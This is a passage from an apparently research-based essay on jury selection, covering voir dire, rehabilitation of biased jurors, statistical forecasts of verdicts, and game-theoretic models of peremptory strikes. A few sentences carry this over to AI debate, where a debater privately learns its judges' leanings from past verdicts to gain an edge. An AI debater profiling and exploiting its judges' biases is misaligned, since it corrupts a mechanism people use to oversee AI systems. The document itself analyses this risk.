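The minimal set, much like the questions many judges ask, covered earlier experience of the legal system and asked people to identify their own biases. The extended set asked about specific attitudes to lawsuits, the kinds of people and companies involved, and the relevant law. Answers to the minimal questions did not predict what people decided, but most answers to the extended questions did, for both verdicts and damages.

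Holland & Hart's *Treat Truncated Voir Dire as Useless*, a litigation consultant's account of an earlier version of the study, reports that minimal questions accounted for 0.6% of the variance in verdicts and 2% in damages, while extended questions accounted for 20% and 19%. The consultant also reports that very few people admitted to a bias, and that those who did were no more biased than everyone else, which matches what Robertson and colleagues found with different cases.

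With the same strikes and the same pool, extended questions would let a lawyer move the jury's average leaning about six times as far as minimal questions would. The gain from strikes is proportional to r, which is about 0.45 for the extended questions and 0.08 for the minimal ones. By this estimate, a lawyer who has heard only the minimal questions gets 8% of the gain that a perfect forecast would deliver. Comparing the values of r², 20% and 0.6%, exaggerates the benefit of longer questioning because it gives a ratio of over 30.

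In a courtroom, r would probably be lower than 0.45. The mock jurors had no reason to worry about what a judge or strangers would think of their replies, and Jones's volunteers changed their answers when they had to speak to someone in authority. The mock jurors also read about a case instead of sitting through a trial, which may have given their existing attitudes more influence. Finally, the 20% describes how closely answers and verdicts were related in the people studied, and forecasts for new people are usually somewhat less accurate.

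Short questioning hurts plaintiffs more than defendants when it leaves jurors' biases hidden. In *An Empirical Examination of Civil Voir Dire*, a working paper from the same research group, Campbell, Salerno and colleagues (2020) concluded that existing biases can harm either side of a civil case but favour defendants overall.

### Coaxing jurors into a promise

When a prospective juror admits to a bias, the judge often tries to rehabilitate the juror. The judge explains that jurors must follow the law and decide on the evidence, and asks whether the person can do that. Many people say yes, and the judge keeps them in the pool.

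The promise matters to the lawyers because challenges for cause are unlimited and peremptory strikes are not. Rose (1999), *The Peremptory Challenge Accused of Race or Gender Discrimination?*, describes 13 felony trials in a North Carolina county. Lawyers in those trials made 11 challenges for cause that the judge refused, and they later used peremptory strikes to remove 10 of those 11 people. A successful rehabilitation can therefore lead a side to use up a strike even if the biased person never joins the jury.

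Salerno and colleagues tested rehabilitation in their experiments by giving the judge's message to only some participants. The message did not weaken the link between participants' earlier attitudes and their decisions, but it did lead them to report that they were less biased. Rehabilitation therefore makes jurors' descriptions of themselves more misleading to anyone trying to forecast their votes.

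An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *The Effects of Rehabilitative Voir Dire on Juror Bias and Decision Making* (Crocker and Kovera, 2010), a judge questioned biased and unbiased mock jurors, either in the standard way or with an attempt at rehabilitation, before they watched a trial involving the insanity defence. Rehabilitation changed their attitudes to that defence and lowered their ratings of the defendant's guilt. The judge's words evidently influenced the jurors, but lower guilt ratings don't show impartiality, which would require the biased jurors to end up closer to the unbiased ones.

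Courts have recently tried educating all jurors about bias instead of questioning the few who admit to it. In *The effects of implicit bias interventions on mock jurors' civil trial decisions*, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) tested whether educational videos or judges' instructions about implicit bias weaken the link between jurors' openly stated racial attitudes and their verdicts. Holland & Hart's *Can You Reliably Ask Jurors Not to Be Biased?* reports that more prejudiced mock jurors gave less favourable verdicts to Black plaintiffs, and that the evidence on whether the instructions help is inconclusive.

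### Reading the person

Trial lawyers often say that they judge prospective jurors by more than their answers. Bermant and Shapard quote a president of the Association of Trial Lawyers of America who claimed that skilled lawyers can detect the "minutest traces" of bias. They call the claim preposterous and note that most of the 420 federal judges whose opinions they had collected disagreed with it.

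Research on lie detection gives little support to the claim either. Pacific Standard's *The Unscientific Science of Jury Selection* cites a review of more than 200 studies in which people correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which means they mistook 39% of truths for lies. Suppose a quarter of the people in a venire are hiding something, and a lawyer does as well as the average person in those studies. About 29% of the people the lawyer suspects will be hiding something, compared with 25% of the whole venire. A lawyer can also ask follow-up questions or check one answer against another, which may help more than watching the juror's face.

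Researchers up to the early 1990s found that trial lawyers disagreed substantially about which information to rely on and which jurors to choose. The lawyers were consistently poor at predicting jurors' verdicts, and the statistical models of the time did only slightly better.

A recent experiment suggests that jurors' answers hold more information than experts extract from them. For *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026), Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues gave 410 mock jurors a questionnaire about their backgrounds, experiences and attitudes, then a summary of a wrongful-termination case, and asked for a verdict. Three professional jury consultants read the questionnaires and case materials and predicted which side each person would favour. The researchers also trained two computer models on the questionnaires and verdicts of 273 jurors and tested them on the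 other 137.

The consultants' majority vote correctly predicted the verdicts of 69% of the 137 people. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, was right for 82%. The other model, which predicts each person's verdict from those of the most similar people, was right for 80%. The sample is small, but even the lower end of the confidence interval puts the random forest about six points ahead of the consultants.

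Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The paper's figures imply that 78 of the 137 people favoured the same side, so someone who always predicted that side would have been right 57% of the time. From the same figures, the correlation (r) between predictions and verdicts is about 0.37 for the consultants and 0.63 for the random forest. With the same strikes, the consultants would therefore have gained a little over half as much as the model.

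The models had learned from 273 people's verdicts in this very case, while the consultants had only the case materials and their own experience. Murthy and colleagues nonetheless describe the two as having identical information. A party could get similar data by paying for a large mock trial. The researchers also left out anyone who favoured neither side, which makes prediction easier, and they tested only one case. Still, the consultants agreed with one another far more often than chance would produce, so they probably shared errors that a fourth consultant would not have corrected.

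An AI debater's situation might more often resemble the models' than the consultants'. People who judge many debates leave a record of verdicts, and a system with access to that record could learn how questionnaire answers relate to decisions without anyone questioning a judge in person.

Lawyers also have a reason to avoid learning too much in open court, because the other side hears every answer. If a defence lawyer gets a prospective juror to express doubts about the police, the prosecutor knows whom to strike. NACDL's *2026 National Voir Dire College Session Summaries* (2026), course material from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, teaches lawyers to look for hostile jurors to remove in the way least likely to expose friendly ones. A debater that worked out its judge's leanings in private would not reveal them to its opponent.

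## Predicting a juror's vote from traits and attitudes

Instead of relying on a lawyer's impression of a juror, a party with enough money can describe the case to a few hundred local people, ask how they would vote, work out which traits and opinions go with each verdict, and look for those in the jury pool. The random forest that outperformed three consultants on a wrongful-termination case was trained in much the same way, but most attempts have predicted votes far less well.

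### Building a forecast

Cleary, in *Scientific Jury Selection*, describes the usual survey. A researcher picks 200 to 300 names at random from the telephone book, reads each person a summary of the case, and asks about the issues it raises, what the person already knows about it, and his or her background and personality. The researcher turns each answer into a number, such as 1 for a veteran and 0 for anyone else, and writes the forecast as

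forecast = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ,

where x₁ to xₖ are one person's answers. If the survey also asked for a verdict, a regression can find the weights, b₀ to bₖ, that bring the forecasts as close as possible to the verdicts people gave. The lawyer can then put a prospective juror's answers into the same equation.

Lawyers can see roughly how old a juror is and learn what he does for a living, but the judge may not let them ask what he thinks of the police. *Conviction Proneness as a Predictor of Sworn Juror Decisions* (Baker, 1984) describes how, to get around this, consultants surveyed people about attitudes that supposedly make them readier to convict, then used regression to predict those attitudes from background traits. Many surveys never ask for a verdict, so their forecasts work only if the traits predict the attitudes and the attitudes predict votes.

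### Four trials on tape

A study reported in 1980 tested how well the backgrounds and attitudes of 367 real jurors predicted their verdicts. The jurors answered questions about themselves and gave verdicts on four taped, simulated trials: a murder, a rape, a robbery, and a civil suit against a transport company over an accident. Each tape lasted about 25 minutes and included the lawyers' opening and closing statements, witness testimony and the judge's instructions. In regressions, the jurors' backgrounds and attitudes explained between 5% and 16% of the variance in verdicts, depending on the trial.

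The psychologist Steven Penrod was probably the author. Cleary cites his *Predictors of jury decision-making in criminal and civil cases* (1990) for results on the same four kinds of trial, so it is probably the published version.

The correlation between forecasts and votes was between 0.22 and 0.40, the square roots of 5% and 16%. Suppose a venire is evenly divided over a case, and a lawyer uses the forecasts to sort it into a friendlier half and a less friendly half. If the forecasts were useless, 50% of each half would vote for the lawyer's side. At r = 0.22, about 59% of the friendlier half and 41% of the other half would. At r = 0.40, the shares would be about two thirds and one third.

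Lawyers have only a few strikes, so they care most about the worst prospects, and forecasts are more reliable for those people. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, then among the tenth of the venire with the worst forecasts, about 70% would vote against the lawyer's side at r = 0.22 and about 84% at r = 0.40. At the lower correlation, the lawyer would still be wrong about roughly three in ten of these people.

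### Why forecasts do worse on new people

The 5% to 16% range appears to describe how well the equations fit the same jurors whose verdicts were used to set the weights. That kind of fit overstates how well the equations would predict other jurors' votes, because regression fits coincidences as well as real patterns. If all four nurses in a sample happen to acquit, the equation will treat nurses as lenient, although the next nurse may be no more lenient than anyone else.

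On average, k useless predictors will explain k/(n − 1) of the variance among n people by chance. With 367 jurors and 20 useless predictors, that is about 5%, as much as the weakest of the four equations explained.

For *The Objective Reality of Evidence and the Utility of Systematic Jury Selection* (Hepburn, 1980), interviewers visited 305 registered voters in St. Louis County, Missouri, and gave them a six-page account based on a real trial. A young Black man was accused of murder after a police officer's death, and the defence argued that the police had falsified evidence. Nine background traits, including age, race, education and military service, explained 8% of the variance in verdicts. Nine columns of random numbers would have explained about 3%. The standard correction for this chance fit lowers the 8% to about 5%, and r from 0.28 to 0.23.

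The same caution applies to newer work. *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex* predicted the verdicts of 156 mock jurors in a rape trial from their demographic traits, personality, past victimisation and belief in myths about rape. The model explained 15% of the variance by one measure and 21% by another, but 12 terms unrelated to the verdicts, the number in the model, would have explained about half as much by chance. It classified 64% of the votes correctly, but the researchers had fitted it to those same votes.

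Testing a forecast on people whose answers were not used to build it shows directly how much of its accuracy is coincidence. Baker did this with 365 jurors who had just sat on criminal trials in the federal court in Brooklyn. They answered 23 questions about crime and the courts and reported how they had voted before deliberating. Baker combined each vote with the split on that jury, because a vote to convict reveals little about a juror when everyone else voted the same way. He divided the jurors at random into two groups, built his equations on one and tested them on the other.

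He first built the kind of equation that consultants used, which predicts attitudes from background. After trying 18 possible predictors, he kept four: education, native language, the size of the juror's workplace, and whether the juror read the *New York Times*. These explained 19% of the variance in how strongly jurors' attitudes favored conviction. When he used this approach to predict the other group's votes, the correlation was 0.09, which chance could easily have produced. He then fitted an equation directly to the votes and added facts about each trial, but the correlation was again 0.09.

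The attitudes seem to have been the weak point. Jurors' readiness to convict, as the questions measured it, had a correlation of only 0.06 with how they voted.

Hepburn's figures show why a forecast that uses traits to estimate attitudes, and then attitudes to predict verdicts, can lose so much accuracy. His nine traits predicted attitudes to punishment with a correlation of 0.39, and those attitudes predicted verdicts with a correlation of 0.29. If the traits affected verdicts only through these attitudes, the forecast's correlation with verdicts would be 0.39 × 0.29, or about 0.11, which is close to what Baker found.

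Baker's result doesn't rule out a weak relationship. With roughly 180 jurors in the second group, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.24. His jurors were also the people left after the lawyers' strikes, so they probably differed from one another less than the people in a venire do. Baker adds that random error in both the questionnaire and the measure of voting can hide a real relationship. But a lawyer works with the same imperfect questionnaire, so error in the answers also limits what the lawyer can gain.

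### Why forecasts do worse on new cases

A juror's willingness to convict in one trial seems to be a poor guide to her vote in another, so a party probably can't avoid paying for a new survey by reusing one from a different trial. The 1980 jurors heard four trials, and Cleary reports that Penrod found only weak links between their votes to convict in different types of case, such as robbery and murder. Diamond (1990), in *Scientific Jury Selection*, likewise concluded that researchers had not found a profile of a good juror for either side that held across cases.

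One reason is that the same trait can push people in opposite directions. Cleary's example is belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. A juror who holds it may be harsh on the defendant for doing wrong, or on the victim for inviting trouble. Jurors often favour defendants who resemble them, but sometimes judge such a defendant more severely, as though he had disgraced the group. In the Florida jury pools, the effect of age likewise reversed depending on the defendant's sex.

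### Demographic traits

The traits a lawyer can see are the easiest to use, but they are weak predictors. Dennis Devine, who led the review of 206 jury studies, and D. E. Caughlin later published a meta-analysis of earlier research, *Do They Matter?* (2014). According to *Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions*, the meta-analysis found that women were slightly more likely than men to convict, whatever the crime, and that the difference appeared especially among student mock jurors. Few real jurors are students, so the difference is probably even smaller in court.

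Results for particular crimes vary more. *Juror characteristics on trial* (2023) cites research in which women were about seven times as likely as men to return a guilty verdict, but it describes the literature on gender as unclear. It also reports that some researchers found older jurors more likely to convict, while others found no link with age.

Even a large gap between groups may explain little of the variance in verdicts. In *Intimate partner rape* (2026), 435 mock jurors gave verdicts in a rape case, and 75% of the women voted guilty, compared with 60% of the men. That gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15, so gender explains about 2% of the variance. A defence lawyer choosing between a man and a woman who were otherwise identical should still prefer the man, because men were 15 percentage points less likely to vote guilty, even though most of both groups did.

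### Attitudes to the law and attitudes to the case

Attitudes generally predict verdicts better than demographic traits do, and much of the research has tried to measure a general tendency to side with the prosecution. Cleary reports that authoritarian jurors, who strongly prefer order, clear rules and powerful leaders, are modestly more likely to convict. The Jury Expert's *Take Me to Your Leader* (2009) describes research in which verdicts were more closely related to legal authoritarianism, a tendency to put crime control ahead of defendants' rights, than to authoritarianism in general.

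The Juror Bias Scale, a questionnaire with 17 items, separates two reasons why someone might convict. As Curley, Munro and Dror (2022), in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, explain, one part measures how likely a person thinks it is that accused people committed the crime, and the other concerns reasonable doubt. The two fit a simple model in which a juror convicts if

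p > t,

where p is the juror's estimate of the probability that the defendant is guilty, and t is how sure the juror must be before voting to convict. Two jurors who both put the probability at 85% will disagree if one requires 80% and the other 90%. A lawyer who knows which number makes a juror dangerous also knows whether to argue about the facts or about the meaning of reasonable doubt.

Questions about the issues in a particular trial usually do better than general ones. Cleary lists several that research has linked to verdicts:

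- attitudes to women, in rape cases;
- attitudes to psychiatrists and the insanity defence, where the defendant pleads insanity;
- attitudes to the death penalty, in capital cases;
- attitudes to lawsuits, which affect the damages that jurors award in civil cases.

A Canadian experiment, *What's in the Box*, compared how well general and specific attitudes predicted verdicts. Of 82 mock jurors, 50 voted guilty before deliberating, and 32 found the defendant not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. Only attitudes to the insanity defence were related to the verdict. Two scales measuring views on punishment were not, although they were related to a score that combined the verdict with jurors' confidence in it. With only 82 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of general attitudes.

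General scales are also a poor substitute for specific questions. *Intimate partner rape* measured mock jurors' confidence in the justice system, readiness to convict, cynicism about the defence, and views on social justice, and separately measured their belief in rape myths. The general scales correlated with belief in rape myths at between about zero and 0.33. Someone who trusts the police and wants criminals punished may or may not believe that women often lie about rape, so a lawyer has to ask about both.

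Hepburn's murder case allows a rough comparison between background and attitudes. He asked four questions about the police, such as whether they would plant evidence on someone suspected of killing an officer, and five about punishment. The two sets of answers correlated with verdicts at 0.30 and 0.29. Together they would explain about 14% of the variance, which gives an r of 0.38, about a third higher than the 0.28 for the nine background traits. The gap would probably be wider for new people, because a model with two scales is less likely to fit chance patterns than one with nine separate traits.

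### How attitudes reach the verdict

Hepburn's data suggest that jurors do decide on the evidence, as trial lawyers who doubt the value of jury selection argue, but that jurors' attitudes affect how they judge it. After people gave a verdict, he asked them to rate how strongly each point supported the side that raised it. Those who trusted the police rated the prosecution's evidence as stronger and the defence's as weaker, though everyone had read the same six pages.

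These ratings were closely related to verdicts. Eight variables, including the ratings, explained 54% of the variance in verdicts. Attitudes added less than two percentage points once the ratings were included. Hepburn concluded that attitudes affected verdicts almost entirely through how people weighed the evidence.

The order of the questions weakens this conclusion, because someone who has just voted to acquit has a reason to describe the defence's evidence as strong. Some of the ratings may therefore be justifications for the verdict rather than causes of it. The 54% also does not show how well a lawyer could forecast votes, since prospective jurors cannot rate evidence they have not heard. Hepburn suggested putting the main points of evidence into the survey instead, so that lawyers could learn which traits go with a favourable reading of them. He added that the same ratings could help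 lawyers decide which points to emphasise, so the survey would help them tailor arguments as well as select jurors.

### The part nobody could predict

Even a perfect questionnaire would leave some of the variance in votes unexplained, because a juror's vote also depends on accidents, such as whether she was paying attention when a witness contradicted himself. She might vote differently if she heard the same case again. Researchers could measure this noise by having people judge the same case again once they have forgotten their first answer. Hepburn interviewed each person once, and Baker's jurors could not hear their trials again, so neither study can separate noise from the effects of traits it didn't ask about.

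To see how large the noise might be, suppose each person has a fixed chance of voting guilty in a given case, and a forecaster knows all of these chances exactly. The forecaster still can't know how each person will vote. The table shows how much of the variance in votes this forecaster could explain when people's chances are spread evenly over a range.

| Chance of voting guilty ranges from | Most variance a forecast could explain |
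|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 1% |
| 30% to 70% | 5% |
| 10% to 90% | 21% |
| 0% to 100% | 33% |

If everyone in the jury pool had between a 30% and a 70% chance of voting a given way, an equation that explained 5% of the variance in votes would predict them about as well as possible. It is therefore a mistake to assume that better research could explain the other 95%.

Real venires probably contain more people whose minds are nearly made up. In the wrongful-termination case, the random forest's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the verdicts of people outside its training data, so they explained about 40% of the variance. Noise therefore accounted for at most about 60%, give or take the error in a sample of 137. The consultants' predictions, at 0.37, explained about 14%, so they missed a good deal that was predictable. Noise would be greater in a full venire, which would include the undecided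 people the experiment left out.

Allowing for noise raises a forecast's correlation without making the forecast more useful. In the example where chances run from 30% to 70%, a correlation of 0.22 with votes corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97 with people's underlying chances. But those chances have a standard deviation of only 0.115, compared with 0.5 for votes. The gain from selecting depends on the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation, which is 0.11 in both cases. The size of the noise does matter for estimating how much a better forecaster, such as a language model trained to predict individual people, could add to what lawyers already achieve.

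### Whether 5% to 16% is too little to matter

The 1980 study concluded that the opinion surveys used in scientific jury selection were an ineffective way to choose jurors and no threat to the impartiality of juries. Its own equations explained little even though they were based on real jurors' verdicts, which consultants who relied on surveys usually didn't have. Baker's test four years later supports the conclusion that surveys are ineffective, since a forecast built with the consultants' method was close to useless on new jurors.

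Cleary cites an estimate that jury selection accounts for 5% to 15% of the variability in verdicts, and that aspects of the trial outside the jury account for the other 85% to 95%. If the estimate rests on experiments like the one in 1980, the second claim does not follow. Everyone in that experiment heard the same tapes, so the evidence could not explain why two people disagreed about the same trial. The unexplained variance came from noise and from differences between jurors that the questions missed. Better questions might detect some of those differences.

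The case for taking small correlations seriously rests on close trials. Suppose a lawyer replaces one juror from the less friendly half of an evenly divided venire with one from the friendlier half. This adds an average of about 0.18 favourable votes to the first ballot at r = 0.22, and about 0.33 at r = 0.40. On Zeisel and Diamond's freehand curve, going from six guilty votes to five lowers the chance of conviction by 19 percentage points, so the replacement would change that chance by between three and six points.

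A gain of three to six points is worth paying for when a defendant faces decades in prison or a company faces a very large award. But it is too small to notice by watching verdicts, because a lawyer who gained five points in every close trial would still lose nearly half of them.

Lieberman (2011), in *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, reviewed three decades of this research and concluded that the method may have some use, but that the studies were too flawed to give a clear answer. Much of the uncertainty comes from treating very different forecasts as one method. Forecasts that use jurors' backgrounds to predict their attitudes, and then those attitudes to predict their votes, have a correlation of about 0.1 with verdicts. Forecasts based on attitudes to the issues in the case can reach 0.3 or 0.4, at least in theory. Doing much better probably requires verdicts on the case itself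 and long, candid answers from jurors, which courts rarely leave time for.

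## How strikes change the make-up of a jury

A lawyer can use a forecast to choose jurors only by striking people, so the gain depends on the court's rules for strikes as well as on how good the forecast is. Courts mostly use one of two procedures, which differ in what a lawyer knows about the replacement when he strikes someone.

### Two ways to strike

Under the struck-jury method, all the prospective jurors answer questions before either side strikes anyone. If each side has 10 strikes and the jury has 12 seats, the court needs at least 32 people, and each side can strike the 10 it likes least.

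The judges in Zeisel and Diamond's trials used strike and replace, in which lawyers strike people in the jury box and other prospective jurors take the empty seats until the jury is complete. In *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts*, Ford (2010) describes it as the predominant method in the United States.

Striking from a full list carries no risk, because the lawyer has seen everyone who could end up on the jury. Under strike and replace, the lawyer has to compare the person in the box with strangers. Ford offers a rule for lawyers who are willing to play the averages. If each side has j strikes left and x seats are still empty, the court will fill those seats from at most 2j + x people, so a lawyer should strike only someone who falls in the worst

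j / (2j + x)

of the population. With ten strikes each and 12 empty seats, that is the worst 31%. The fraction changes as the seats fill, so a lawyer may accept someone in the afternoon whom he would have struck in the morning.

A cautious lawyer would strike fewer people than the rule suggests, because the replacement may be worse. Ford quotes a legal newspaper's story about a lawyer suing a cardiologist. The lawyer struck a nurse and got a physician's husband, then struck the husband and got a cardiology student. By then he had no strikes left and wanted the nurse back.

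Even with a full list, the power of a strike depends on how the court picks the jury from the people left over. Suppose 60 people are on the list and each side has 12 strikes. If the court seats the first 12 people not struck, only the first 36 can serve, and each side can remove a third of them. If the court draws the jury at random from everyone left, all 60 could serve, and each side can remove only a fifth.

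### Guessing who comes next

In the 1970s, statisticians and game theorists worked out how two skilled opponents should play strike and replace. Roth, Kadane and DeGroot (1976), in *Optimal Peremptory Challenges in Trials by Juries*, solved a version in which potential jurors are considered one at a time. After questioning, each side knows both sides' estimates of the person's chance of voting to convict.

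Their simplest example has one seat to fill and one strike for each side. A person's chance of voting guilty is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the two sides always agree on it. The solution comes from working backwards:

- If both sides have used their strikes, the next person takes the seat unseen. That person's chance of voting guilty averages 50%.
- If only the prosecution has a strike left, it removes anyone below 50%. Half the time it keeps the person, whose chance then averages 75%, and half the time it gets a replacement who averages 50%. The overall average is 62.5%.
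- A defence lawyer who strikes the first person therefore hands the prosecution an expected 62.5%. He should strike only someone above that figure.

By the same reasoning, the prosecution should strike only someone below 37.5%. Both sides accept anyone in between, including a person at 60% whom the defence would rather not have, because using a strike leaves the opponent with the only one.

The sides may also disagree about a prospective juror. Roth and colleagues found that if a juror looks bad to both sides, the side that must decide first should accept, which forces the opponent to use a strike. In an example where the sides' estimates were unrelated, deciding first gave either side an advantage of about three percentage points. When the sides always agree, the order makes no difference.

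Brams and Davis (1978), in *Optimal Jury Selection*, solved the game for a full jury when both sides share the same estimate of how likely each person is to vote to convict. Each side's decision depends on that estimate, how such estimates are spread across the population, the number of empty seats, and the number of strikes each side has left. At every stage, the defence strikes anyone above one cut-off, the prosecution strikes anyone below a lower one, and people in between are seated, so the two sides never want to strike the same person.

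These solutions assume that each side knows a great deal, including the other side's opinion, which Roth and colleagues called perhaps unrealistic. DeGroot and Kadane (1980) kept a similar assumption in *Optimal Challenges for Selection*, which extended the game from jurors to any set of items that two parties choose by veto.

The models also calculate the chance of conviction by multiplying the 12 jurors' separate chances of voting guilty, as though jurors never persuaded each other. Twelve jurors who each have a 90% chance of voting guilty would then convict 28% of the time. Replacing one of them with a juror who has a 10% chance would cut that to 3%. In Kalven and Zeisel's trials, juries that began with 7 to 11 guilty votes still convicted 86% of the time, so a single friendly juror helps the defence far less than the models imply. A lawyer who followed the models exactly would put too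 much effort into getting one likely holdout.

### Extreme jurors and one-sided juries

Courts defend strikes mainly as a way to remove people at both extremes. Letting lawyers see the full list of candidates before they strike does this well if they know whom to remove. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2021) simulates 50,000 jury selections in each of several settings, with 12 seats and six strikes a side. The simulated lawyers know each candidate's chance of voting guilty. When candidates come up one at a time, the lawyers use the strategy from Brams and Davis's solution to the game.

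Random selection put at least one person from the most lenient tenth of the population on more than 70% of juries. Strike and replace cut this to between 27% and 29%, and striking from a full list cut it to under 1%. With a full list, one side will always find and remove a lone extreme person. Under strike and replace, that person may turn up after that side has run out of strikes.

Strike and replace can even make an extreme juror more likely than random selection would. Moro and Van der Linden give an example with one seat and one strike per side, where three quarters of the population are almost certain to acquit and the rest are almost certain to convict. The prosecution will probably use its strike on the first person, which leaves only the defence with a strike and makes an extremely lenient juror more likely. They found this only in very lopsided populations.

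Strikes remove extreme individuals, but *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection* (Flanagan, 2015) shows that under both common procedures, they make it more likely that everyone on the jury comes from the same end of the spectrum. It also shows that no strike procedure can be relied on to make such juries less likely.

Strikes exaggerate any chance imbalance in the venire, the group of people from which the jury is chosen. Suppose half the population is more lenient than average and half is harsher. If 12 people are picked at random, all 12 will be lenient in about one jury in 4,000. Now suppose the court calls 24 people and gives each side six strikes, and both sides know exactly who is lenient. If at least 18 of the 24 are lenient, the defence can remove all the harsh ones, and the prosecution's six strikes still leave 12 lenient people. That happens in about one jury in 88.

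Strikes also make the members of each jury more alike. In one of Ford's simulations, members' chances of voting guilty ranged from about 30% to 80% on the average randomly chosen jury. When each side could strike 24 of 60 potential jurors, the range shrank to between 52% and 60%.

### Minority jurors

When both sides have the same number of strikes, the smaller group in the venire loses a larger share of its members. If a venire of 24 has 16 people who favour conviction and eight who favour acquittal, and each side strikes six opponents, ten of the 16 remain but only two of the eight. If an ethnic minority leans towards acquittal, or lawyers believe it does, its members will lose seats in the same way even when no lawyer cares about ethnicity.

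The table shows the share of juries with at least one minority member in Moro and Van der Linden's results, depending on how far apart the minority's and majority's views are. The minority makes up 10% of the population and tends towards acquittal.

| Difference between the groups | Random selection | Strike and replace | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 72% | 67% | 64% |
| Moderate | 72% | 47% | 38% |
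| Extreme | 72% | 17% | 2% |

Showing lawyers the full list removes more extreme jurors but keeps fewer minority jurors, because the lawyers can see exactly whom they need to remove. Some judges prefer strike and replace because they think a lawyer who does not know the replacement will find it harder to strike people by race. The simulations support this view, though the two procedures produce similar results unless the groups have very different views.

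More strikes keep more extreme jurors off the jury, but also more minority members. A court that uses the full list can therefore allow fewer strikes and still do well on both counts. In one of Moro and Van der Linden's settings, for almost any number of strikes under strike and replace, a smaller number under the full list both excluded extreme jurors and seated minority members more often.

All of these figures are for lawyers who forecast perfectly. Real lawyers would remove fewer extreme people and, if they judged people as individuals, fewer members of a minority. But if they used race as a clue, those who forecast poorly could remove more minority jurors than those who forecast well.

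### Can equal strikes change the conviction rate?

If the two sides have equal strikes and equal skill, it seems the conviction rate should stay the same. Ford tested this with two models.

In one of Ford's models, lawyers know only how often each person would convict across criminal trials in general. Ford assumed that most people fall near the middle, with an average of 55.6%. Even 24 strikes a side from a venire of 60 raised the average juror's chance of voting guilty by less than half a percentage point. Striking people at both ends moves the jury from the average person towards the median person, and in this population the two were nearly the same. In a much more lopsided population, 24 strikes a side raised the average from 83.3% to 86.9%.

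In the other model, lawyers know exactly how each person would vote in the case. If 65% of the population would vote guilty, a random jury starts with 7.8 guilty votes on average. That average rises to 9.4 when each side has six strikes, and to 11.6 when each has 24. Applying Kalven and Zeisel's table of first ballots to this model suggests that six strikes a side would raise the conviction rate from about 74% to 84%, even though neither side has an advantage in strikes or skill.

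Most of that change depends on perfect knowledge. If the lawyers' forecasts had a predictive correlation of 0.3, the same strikes would raise the share of guilty votes only from 65% to about 66%. So equal strikes favour the side that already has the majority, but only slightly at realistic levels of skill.

Flanagan also found that strikes help the prosecution when conviction requires a unanimous jury, the population is evenly divided, and both sides have the same number of strikes. A plausible reason is that strikes make one-sided juries more common, and the prosecution needs all 12 votes while the defence needs only one to prevent a conviction. This result assumes that jurors do not persuade each other. Under Kalven and Zeisel's table, where early majorities usually win, one-sided juries help each side equally often, and the conviction rate in an evenly divided population stays at about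 45% with or without strikes.

### What one side's strikes are worth

The power of each side's strikes is hard to see when the contest is equal, so suppose only the defence can strike. The gain from selecting is r × i × σ, where i is the distance the strikes move the average forecast and is determined by the number of strikes.

Suppose the forecasts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where higher numbers mean a person is more likely to convict. The defence strikes the fraction p of the venire with the highest forecasts. Let z be the normal quantile of p, the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, and let φ(z) be the height of the curve there. Because the curve is symmetrical, the defence's cut-off is at −z, where the height is also φ(z).

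The average forecast of the people left is the sum of x × φ(x) over everything below the cut-off, divided by the share of people who remain. That sum equals −φ(z), because the slope of φ at any point x is −x × φ(x). The share who remain is 1 − p, so the average forecast falls by

i = φ(z) / (1 − p),

and the average leaning falls by r × φ(z) / (1 − p) standard deviations. Striking a tenth of the venire gives an i of about 0.19, striking a fifth gives 0.35, and striking half gives 0.80.

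In a federal felony trial, a venire of 28 people is enough for 12 jurors, ten defence strikes and six prosecution strikes. Suppose the prosecution uses none of its strikes, the defence's forecasts have an r of 0.3, and the evidence would divide the venire evenly. The defence strikes 10 of the 28 people, so p is 0.36, z is −0.37 and φ(z) is 0.373. Dividing φ(z) by 0.64, the share who remain, gives an i of 0.58. The average leaning falls by 0.3 × 0.58, or about 0.17 standard deviations.

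Before the strikes, half the people were on the guilty side of the dividing line. The strikes move the bell curve 0.17 standard deviations toward the not-guilty side, so each juror's chance of voting guilty on the first ballot falls from 50% to about 43%. If the jurors' votes are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of each possible first-ballot split, and Kalven and Zeisel's table gives the chance of conviction for each split.

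| Guilty votes on first ballot | Chance of conviction | Share of juries, no strikes | Share of juries, ten defence strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 to 5 | 2% | 38.7% | 57.9% |
| 6 | 50% | 22.6% | 20.1% |
| 7 to 11 | 86% | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| 12 | 100% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Multiplying each share by its chance of conviction and adding the results gives a conviction rate of about 45% without strikes and 30% with them. Strikes lower the share of guilty votes by only seven points but the conviction rate by 15, because a small shift in votes turns many narrow majorities for guilt into narrow majorities for acquittal. A single judge drawn from the same 18 people would convict 43% of the time. In AI debate, a majority vote among several judges, which Irving and colleagues suggested as a remedy for bias, would likewise magnify the effect of a skewed judge pool.

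Changing one condition at a time shows how much the result depends on each of them.

| Conditions | Guilty votes on first ballot | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided venire, no strikes | 50% | 45% |
| 10 defence strikes, r = 0.1 | 48% | 40% |
| 10 defence strikes, r = 0.3 | 43% | 30% |
| 10 defence strikes, r = 0.6 | 36% | 17% |
| 10 defence and 6 prosecution strikes, both r = 0.3 | 48% | 40% |
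| 8 strikes each, both r = 0.3 | 50% | 45% |
| 85% of the venire would convict, no strikes | 85% | 88% |
| 85% would convict, 10 defence strikes, r = 0.3 | 81% | 86% |

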